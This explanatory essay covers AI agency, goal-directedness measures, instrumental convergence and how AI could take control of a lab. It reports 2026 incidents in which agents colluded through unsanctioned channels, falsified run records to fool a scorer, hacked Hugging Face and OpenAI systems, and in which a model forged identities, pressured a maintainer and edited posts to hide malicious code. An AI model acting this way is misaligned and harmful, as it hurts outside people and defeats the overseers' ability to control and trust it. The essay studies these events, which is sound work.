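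Whether a system is an agent can depend on what we count as part of it. If an engineer altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently for that heater. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different network in a different environment. The finished network usually is not, because its parameters no longer change, but there are exceptions. A language model that reads in its prompt that the left and right keys have swapped places may press the other key without any change to its parameters.

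MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify Dennett's idea. To score a mouse, they pick a goal it might have, such as getting the cheese. They imagine mice that pursue this goal at every level of competence and find the one that best predicts the real mouse's choices. Each imagined mouse chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the value of the option (1 for cheese, -1 for none) and β is the mouse's competence. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the cheese. The score is the average log probability of the real mouse's choices under the best-fitting imagined mouse, minus their average log probability under a coin toss.

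For a single choice between two options, where the system picks the better one with probability p, the score works out as:

score = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 - p) ln(1 - p)

| Picks the better option | Average log-probability, best imagined mouse | Average log-probability, coin toss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | -0.693 | 0.69 |
| Nine times in ten | -0.325 | -0.693 | 0.37 |
| Eight times in ten | -0.500 | -0.693 | 0.19 |
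| Half the time | -0.693 | -0.693 | 0 |

One mistake in ten nearly halves the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident, and always failing by accident is as unlikely as always succeeding. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. When researchers enlarged the target on a grid beside a cliff in one experiment, the best possible behaviour scored lower because many other ways of moving would also have reached the target.

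The result depends heavily on which goal the observer tests. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score if the tested goal is to produce exactly that output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little use in measuring how goal-directed a language model is when the goal concerns only the text it produces. We would have to look at the text's effect on something else, such as whether a program runs or a customer buys a product.

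Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. A mouse that badly wants cheese scores zero in a maze with no cheese, because it can do no better there than a mouse that wanders at random. The paper describes a partial remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what a system can do in controlled tasks, then work out the best result it could get with those skills and see how close it comes.

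Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection is harder to answer. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because the result always depends on how the observer describes the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals would lead it along the same path through the maze. The measures can still be useful for prediction, but only in settings like those where they were taken. In new settings the possible goals lead to different behaviour, and forecasters most want to know what a very large system would do there.

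### OmegaStar, GPT-7 and the bureaucracy

During a game, OmegaStar would clearly count as an agent in Dennett's sense. Its training rewards winning, so "it is trying to win" would predict its moves far better than any short description of its parameters. It is much less clear what it would do when no game is on. Training would reward a network for knowing good moves in each of 30,000 games, for trying to win whatever game it is playing, or for trying to get a high score by any means. All three kinds of network would behave the same as long as playing well is the only way to score. Outside training, a network that only knew good moves would have nothing to pursue, while one that tried to get high scores might interfere with the people or computers that keep the score.

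Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network can perform well in training even though it has learned the wrong goal. They trained a network on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network often ran past it to the end.

Some of the games take hundreds of hours, but hardly any would reward a plan that takes years. But Kokotajlo's extra game, keeping chat users engaged, already involves real people. If OmegaStar's developers measured engagement over many months, training would reward it for influencing what people do and want over that time, and this goal would not need to carry over from a game to the world. OmegaStar might also pass Kenton's test after training ended, because thousands of games with different rules reward a network that can quickly work out what its actions do.

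GPT-7's training rewards only giving a high probability to the next token. The text already exists, so no prediction can change it. A network that tried to steer events through its predictions would gain nothing in training, and it would do worse whenever the steering made a prediction less accurate. Kenton's test also suggests that this training wouldn't produce an agent, even if we include the training process in the test. If GPT-7's output had different effects on the world, the same library of text would still produce the same network.

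However, people with goals wrote much of that text. To predict a general's letters, GPT-7 has to model what the general wants and what he would do to get it. Some researchers therefore see a language model as a simulator of characters, a view that the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. On this view, the goals belong to the character and last only as long as the text continues in that character. A prompt in the voice of the general's enemy would produce the opposite goals, and neither set would carry over to the next conversation.

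This is reassuring about GPT-7 alone, but less so about what people might build with it. If someone connects its output to a web browser, a character's plan for a theft could lead to a real theft. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen describes thinking the danger of planning inside a supposedly passive AI was mostly theoretical until seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. The simulator view also fits a predictor less well after a lab trains it further with reinforcement learning. That training rewards finished tasks across many prompts, so it could strengthen the same tendencies in every character the model plays.

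The GPT-7 bureaucracy's goal is written in the text file that each call passes to the next, and no single call has to aim at it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, a common form of reinforcement learning with two parts. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions based on those predictions. Together they aim at a high reward, though neither part does so alone. An analyst who treats both parts as a single agent would correctly conclude that the system is trying to influence the world, while treating the critic as the only decision-maker would lead to the opposite conclusion.

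A bureaucracy would work in much the same way if one call drafted plans, another rated them against the goal file, and others carried out the best one. It could pass Kenton's test without any new training. If a website stopped responding, the next call would read about the failure in the notes and draft another plan. The bureaucracy would keep its goal in new surroundings because it would still use the same file. People could also read and change that file, which they could not do with a goal stored in OmegaStar's parameters.

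Kokotajlo's search for the best bureaucracy makes the file less trustworthy. Over 50,000 generations, the search keeps the bureaucracies that score best, regardless of what is in their files. A bureaucracy whose file is about helping customers might survive because its calls have become good at impressing the evaluators. The file would then be a poor guide to what the whole system does.

### Why people turn tools into agents

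Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even very advanced AI could remain a tool. His example, which Branwen quotes, is Google Maps. It rates the possible routes and shows the driver the best one. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. In most software, Karnofsky wrote, the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose what comes after it.

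Branwen replies that they will usually choose to let the program act. Customers want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If a human supervisor takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, no improvement to the trading program can make decisions more than twice as fast. People who played chess with the help of computers at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, including mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

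Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act, and it can also choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting helps. The argument also counts very different kinds of choices as actions. A network that chooses which part of an image to examine is acting in Branwen's sense, but that choice doesn't give it a goal outside the image. The argument shows that good predictors will make many choices about their own computation, but not that they will have goals in the world.

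The economic argument is stronger, but because it is about what people will do, it gives good reason to expect someone to build the bureaucracy and no reason to expect GPT-7 to become an agent by itself. *Tools want to become agents* suggests how a tool could contribute to this change. If someone asks a tool for the most efficient plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool act, since it may be the cleverest resource available. A person would still have to accept that plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, claims that no such decision is necessary, because AIs become more driven as people train them to be more effective. This is plausible for training that rewards results, as OmegaStar's does, but harder to apply to training that rewards only prediction.

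Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about nanotechnology and AI, proposed instead that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. One might design circuits, another test them and another write the software, and people would combine them as each job required. Together, he argued, the services could do whatever a single general agent could, including improving AI, without any of them having a long-term goal. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* objects that the methods for building a well-behaved general AI out of such parts would probably also make it trivial to build a badly behaved agent. It also quotes Drexler, who wrote that he took the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated". Drexler's services and Kokotajlo's bureaucracy could contain the same calls to the same network. They differ in whether someone joins the calls into a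 continuous loop with a lasting goal.

MacDermott and colleagues cite Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, among the researchers who call for AI that is deliberately not an agent. In his 2023 proposal, the AI would work like an idealised scientist, forming theories about the world and answering questions with probabilities, but it would not act. GPT-7's training comes fairly close to this, except that GPT-7 predicts what people would write rather than what is true. Branwen's economic argument applies here too, because an AI that can estimate which plan would succeed already does most of what an agent does, and its owner can add the rest cheaply. People could build Bengio's system, but they would have to keep choosing not to extend it into an agent.

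### Would intelligence alone produce a goal?

Some writers have tried to derive agency from intelligence itself. Suppose a machine prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap its juice for coffee, the coffee for tea and the tea for juice, which leaves it with the drink it started with and three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument that people base on such cases:

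1. Theorems show that an agent will be liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards, unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Maximising expected utility means giving every outcome a number, adding up those numbers for each action, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome, and choosing the action with the highest total. People usually add that such systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

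Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, denied that this last claim follows. Grace (2021) restates his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, using the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, but it is harmless. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that an AI maximises one doesn't help us predict what it will do. MacDermott and colleagues met the same problem when they considered scoring a language model on its own text.

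Thornley attacks the first premise instead. In the best-known of the supposed theorems, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem isn't about strategies that are worse by the agent's own standards. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If the dollar doesn't, you have a gap in your preferences, which violates completeness.

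A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering you the album for your egg, and then the same egg less a dollar for the album. Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once you had given up the egg, you would refuse the egg less a dollar. If you know which trades are coming and your other preferences are consistent, this policy protects you from every money pump of this kind and never makes you act against your preferences. You would still have the gap, so nobody could represent you as maximising expected utility.

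Some critics thought Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. His argument undermines the proof, but it does not show that advanced systems will lack goals, because someone who can't rank the egg against the album may still plan cleverly to get one of them.

Grace replies to Shah that a system with conflicting preferences is under pressure to become more coherent, even though an outside observer may be able to find some utility function that fits any behaviour. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays a dollar more than at first and cannot attend the classes. If the assistant would rather keep its owner's money, it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Its makers also have a reason to correct it, and competitors that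 waste less will do better. Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average, because a system that stops working against itself has more effect on the world.

She qualifies this by noting that people remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years under the same pressures, and that the pressures may not affect a system with nothing like preferences. These pressures would also affect Kokotajlo's systems differently. A version of OmegaStar that wasted resources by reversing its decisions would lose games, and training would correct it. GPT-7 would do worse if it became too consistent, because it has to predict what inconsistent people write. If it treated their preferences as more consistent than they are, it would assign too little probability to their actual words.

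### From having a goal to seeking power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists three such steps: gathering resources, staying in operation and preventing interference. Each helps with almost any goal, so a system that pursues its goal strongly enough will tend to take them. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes could both use more computers, and neither can do its work if someone switches it off.

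The claim is about systems that are already agents, so it can't explain how a system becomes one. It also applies only if the system has a goal that more resources would help it achieve, and enough time to use them. A data centre would not help the twitching creature, or a predictor whose only task is to predict the next token. Even with a suitable goal, seeking power makes sense only if the likely gain outweighs the risk of failure.

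OmegaStar might learn to gather resources and defend itself more directly. In StarCraft and many other strategy games, a player who does not gather resources and defend a base will lose, so training would reward these actions thousands of times. A network could learn to do this in games without reasoning that resources are useful for any goal, and it might or might not do the same elsewhere.

A system with a distant goal may show signs of it early. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that can influence a later outcome only through some intermediate state must be at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. So an AI working towards something next year, which it can affect only through what it brings about this week, should leave evidence this week. That evidence may be hard to recognise, because an observer has to know which intermediate state to measure.

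### What only observation can settle

We can't tell from any of these arguments which goal training would actually put into a very large network, or whether that goal would survive outside training. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025, looking for eight properties that could lead to a loss of human control. They judged the evidence for agency "weakly plausible", meaning it pointed towards agency but came from a few studies or narrow experiments. The rating was low more because the tests were weak than because the results were negative, and none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for thinking that its findings would hold in everyday use. The reviewers also counted autonomy and generality as parts of agency, so even a high rating would not have shown that a system was pursuing a goal of its own.

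Researchers can learn more by changing a trained system's surroundings than by watching it succeed in familiar ones. They can block its usual route, move the target from where it was in training, or stop scoring it, and see whether it finds another way to the same result. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because the system may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it in the new setting.

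## What AI agents did in 2026, and what it says about agency

In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally tested what AI agents do when they can't reach a goal in the usual way. It gave tens of thousands of them hacking exercises, many of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

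Companies call a language model an "AI agent" when it runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, so that it can act, read the result and act again. This use of the term leaves open whether the system has agency. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task and computing budget.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and from transcripts of about 1,300 runs. The transcripts include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. We can judge what the agents believed or wanted only from this reasoning and their actions, and the reasoning may omit some of what influenced them.

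### The attack on Hugging Face

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be done with the specified flaw. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

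Late on 8 July, one agent noticed that others were running. A few hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it left them a message asking for ideas. Others found the message and replied. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and by 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

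The agents quickly worked out how to get the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent most of the next few days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI was not using.

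The agents divided up the work. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and many agents passed on parts of what they received. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newer agent. Some agents tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version. Others tried to falsify the records of their own runs, and at least 96 transcripts contain faked results, all of them small tests.

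The agents also developed rules for working together. They could place a "hold" on shared equipment, name an owner for a job, or give others a chance to veto a risky step. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered.

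The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might contain clues about the scorer. One agent got limited access on 10 July, and when it got further the next morning, hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined in. They got round Hugging Face's safeguards and reached private databases and code. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their runs had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

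The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To gain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
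| To do a job that another agent had assigned, or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the software under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The model judged that the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that refused completely after recognising another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious. A second agent continued the attack but would not restart or delete the company's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent, apparently the one that had first got into Hugging Face, vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating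 a real person.

No agent tried to alert a human. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six that even considered it.

The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. By 13 July they had administrator access to the store from which its agents install software, and OpenAI has said the compromise of its infrastructure continued after that date. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the later events, which fell outside the period they were asked to study.

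### How far to trust the account

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions and a range of dates. This scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse. OpenAI could remove any information that was not public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model, so they could not test how it would have behaved in other conditions.

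Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 per cent of the attackers ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

This matters more for the table of reasons than for the counts of agents and messages. The number of agents on the board comes from a simple text search, and the number of messages from a copy of the board. The table comes from Sol's reading, which the investigators did not have time to check in detail. If Sol was too charitable, the agents may have been less concerned with helping one another than the report suggests, or more willing to deceive.

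### A shared aim or a hard push at the task

The agents may have come to share an aim that outlasted any single run, such as helping what many of them called "the collective". Or each may just have been pushing very hard at the task OpenAI had given it, and found the others useful. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls incidents like this one "genie behavior". The label suggests the second reading, since the genie in the stories grants the wish in a way nobody wanted.

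The best evidence for a shared aim is that some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Several experiments could reveal something about the scorer only if an agent ended its run early or disabled the software it was supposed to attack. Some agents looked for volunteers. One agent promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went through with it after another agent told it that the results would "save hundreds". A second gave up a very large remaining budget. A third tried an experiment that might crash its run, and sent no more messages.

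However, many of the volunteers thought they had nothing to lose, because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and believed the scorer would fail them for it. Others had almost used up their budgets. But the agent that had invented one of these experiments still expected to pass, and it removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its task was too high. This is what we would expect if agents put their own tasks first and helped when they had little to lose.

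Two other observations fit the second reading. The leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the agents it had sent found no connection to their targets. When agents discussed falsifying records, they almost always wanted to fool the scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people.

The second reading is less able to explain why agents helped others when they gained nothing from it. Agents gave away discoveries, and some described this in their reasoning as altruistic. Training could have produced this behavior without any loyalty to the group. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If agents that used the boards scored better, training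 would have strengthened the habit, but the investigation did not cover this.

The work did continue after individual runs ended, whatever the agents' goals were. When an agent stopped, its notes stayed on the board, and others with similar tasks picked them up. Kokotajlo's imagined GPT-7 bureaucracy would keep its goal in much the same way, in a text file that each call passes to the next. At OpenAI, nobody had to build this arrangement, because it needed only a place to write and a supply of new agents that had the same goal. The agents shared a goal because OpenAI gave thousands of them the same kind of test.

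On balance, the evidence suggests that the agents pursued an assigned goal very hard and had also learned to help one another. They were clearly agents by definitions based on whether a system adapts, since they changed their methods whenever one failed. It is much less clear whether they had any aim that would have survived a change of task. Researchers could test this by giving the agents solvable tasks with nothing in common and seeing whether they still gave up good chances of success to help one another.

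### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

A second incident came to light two weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing seven models on a hacking challenge in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 did so nine times in 43 runs. The tenth case involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

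In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, much as had happened at OpenAI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 acted the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. One agent also left public messages for others working on the challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found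 the messages and reused the accounts.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. If it had concluded this from the evidence, stronger evidence that they were real should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. When an agent's record becomes too long, its software replaces the record with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

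With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 facts added. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three of the models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

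An explicit order not to attack made much more difference than facts about harm. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs. Those three attacks are worrying, but the model seems to have been pursuing the task within the limits it had been told about, and paying little attention to limits it could have worked out for itself.

The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the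 motive was probably to finish the task, though they say this is hard to establish.

To find out how common the behaviour was, they built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
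| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low score can have causes other than restraint. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be difficult in practice. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that it would be harmful or outside the task. Those three are newer than Mythos 5 and look like an improvement. However, newer Claude models also suspected that someone was testing their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models thought nobody was watching.

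In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. It may have attacked because it knew that nobody could get hurt.

### Consistent aims or random mistakes

Both incidents involved long and difficult tasks, and one line of research suggests that AI systems should become less purposeful in such tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split the average squared error into two parts:

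error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the squared error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 otherwise also has a squared error of 9, but its average is correct, so its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 10 and 16 averages 13, so bias and variance contribute 9 each and its incoherence is 0.5.

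The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the rise.

The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, which the study tested up to 32 billion parameters, bigger models made fewer mistakes of every kind. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that very capable systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

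The replays of Mythos 5 do not fit this prediction well. With all 16 facts added, the model attacked every time, a consistent failure late in a long task. But in the original test it took unsanctioned action in only nine of 43 runs. Whether an attack began seems to have depended partly on chance, and once one had begun, the model was very hard to divert. A measure based only on final results would combine these two stages. The study's models were also much weaker. The leading ones were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025.

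We also can't infer much about a thousand agents working together from the low coherence of one. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduces incoherence, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. The message board may have had a similar effect, since agents checked one another's discoveries and dropped ideas that others had shown to be wrong. For instance, several agents guessed that crashes followed a regular schedule, and others soon disproved it. But combining attempts doesn't correct a mistake that every agent shares. The agents all believed in the imaginary check on their records, and together they pursued that mistake much further than any of them could have alone.

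### What the older evidence was worth

Before these incidents, most evidence about loss of control came from experiments, which Uuk and colleagues graded in their review of 19 studies. They scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to other settings. A study that failed badly on any of these counted as "speculative". The results for the eight properties were:

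| Property | Studies | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 2 | Speculative |
| Pursuing the wrong goal outside training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in how it is scored | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Awareness of its own situation | 6 | Weakly implausible |
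| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Some studies covered more than one property, so the numbers add up to more than 19. The reviewers also graded the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This grade measures the strength of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. A property could be almost certain to appear and still get this grade if all the tests for it were poor. The list may also favour evidence that the dangers are real, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than negative ones.

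The grades also describe systems released by mid-2025, and at least one grade is badly out of date. The reviewers rated models' awareness of their own situation "weakly implausible", largely because models had failed a well-designed test of it. A year later, GPT-6 Astra recognised AISI's simulation in almost nine runs out of ten. Most of the older studies of deception had prompted the model to deceive or pushed it strongly in that direction, whereas Mythos 5 invented identities and edited its earlier posts without being told to.

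Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can ever get the best evidence about the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test could hurt someone. The two incidents in July came closer to such a test than any study in the review, because the targets were a real company and a real maintainer. They were also unusual, since both tests called for hacking and the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the models have.

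## Taking control of an AI company

In July 2026 AI agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's computers, but they did not take control of the company, because its managers still decided what to build, whom to pay and when to switch the agents off. Powerbase ability, the ability to take control of a leading lab, must therefore involve more than a break-in. The exchange in *How would something like OmegaStar be transformative?* left open how much more.

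*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To delay a product, for example, managers have to know its state, agree on a delay, and have staff and software that carry it out. They can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A manager who no longer understands how a program works may still decide whether to sell it. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it. If AI agents scrambled a lab's records, the managers might be unable to run the lab, but the agents would not be running it either.

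### Five things to control

An AI system could control at least five things in a lab, including the model weights, the parameter values that make up a trained model.

| What the system controls | What this lets it do | Whether people can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Run copies of itself or other programs | Usually, because the company knows where its data centres are and can switch them off |
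| Model weights | Copy a model or change it | The company can replace a changed model with a clean copy, but it cannot recall a copy that has left the building |
| Training of later models | Influence what those models learn to do | Yes, by going back to an earlier version, if someone knows when the interference began |
| Information that leaders see | Steer decisions without making them | Only if the leaders suspect something and have another source |
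| Legal and financial decisions | Sign contracts, spend money, hire and dismiss people | The board can withdraw the authority, but the money may be gone |

An AI system could have one kind of control over a company without having the others. A model that writes the weekly safety summary has some control over what the leaders know, even if it can't start any programs. An agent that has taken over half a data centre still can't sign a lease on another one.

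Control over information affects every other kind of control, because people take back control only when they know they have lost it. A company that receives false reports about its data centre may see no reason to shut the AI down, even though it still can.

### One model, three jobs

Which of these a system could get hold of depends largely on its affordances, the actions open to it. These can change completely while the model stays the same:

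| Job | What the model can usually do | What it could influence in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Send text to a user, who decides what to do with it | The beliefs of staff who use it |
| Coding agent | Read and change files, and run programs within a budget | The software it works on and a small share of the computers |
| Automated researcher | Start training runs, launch other agents and report the results | Computers, weights, later models and part of what the leaders read |

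Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, points out in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the models behind the attack also work as chatbots. As agents, they had a command line, but each had only the task and budget OpenAI had given it. They could not start new agents in the period she studied, so they had to recruit one another. Most researchers at a lab can start new agents whenever they like, and an AI system with a researcher's permissions could do the same.

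A list of permissions may not cover everything a system can do, because a capable system may find actions that nobody meant to allow. For example, OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, but they found a way to communicate. A system's affordances therefore depend partly on its capability, so uncertainty about its capability adds to uncertainty about its affordances.

OmegaStar can talk to billions of people, but it has no access to its developers' files or computers. To take over the lab, it would have to persuade employees to carry out every step. GPT-7 alone can do even less, since it only returns predictions to whoever asks for them.

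The GPT-7 bureaucracies have more resources, including the function for training new versions of GPT-7. Their budget limits how much control this gives them over the lab's later models. At six FLOP per parameter per token and one token per call, a bureaucracy's 100 million calls use 6 x 10^25 FLOP, a billionth of what it took to train GPT-7. A bureaucracy could use its whole budget to train an existing copy on about 100 million more tokens, roughly the text of a thousand novels. That might well change how the copy behaves, but it would affect the lab's next model only if the lab adopted the copy or gave the bureaucracy a far bigger budget.

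*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* also notes that OmegaStar could take GPT-7's place in the bureaucracies. OmegaStar would then have all of GPT-7's tools, with no change to its own network.

### Seizure and delegation

An AI system could gain control of an AI company by seizing powers that the company did not mean to give it. The company could also delegate control to the system, one job after another, because the system does each job faster or better. Someone would object to a seizure if they knew about it, but everyone may know about each step of delegation without anyone ever deciding how much control the system should have overall.

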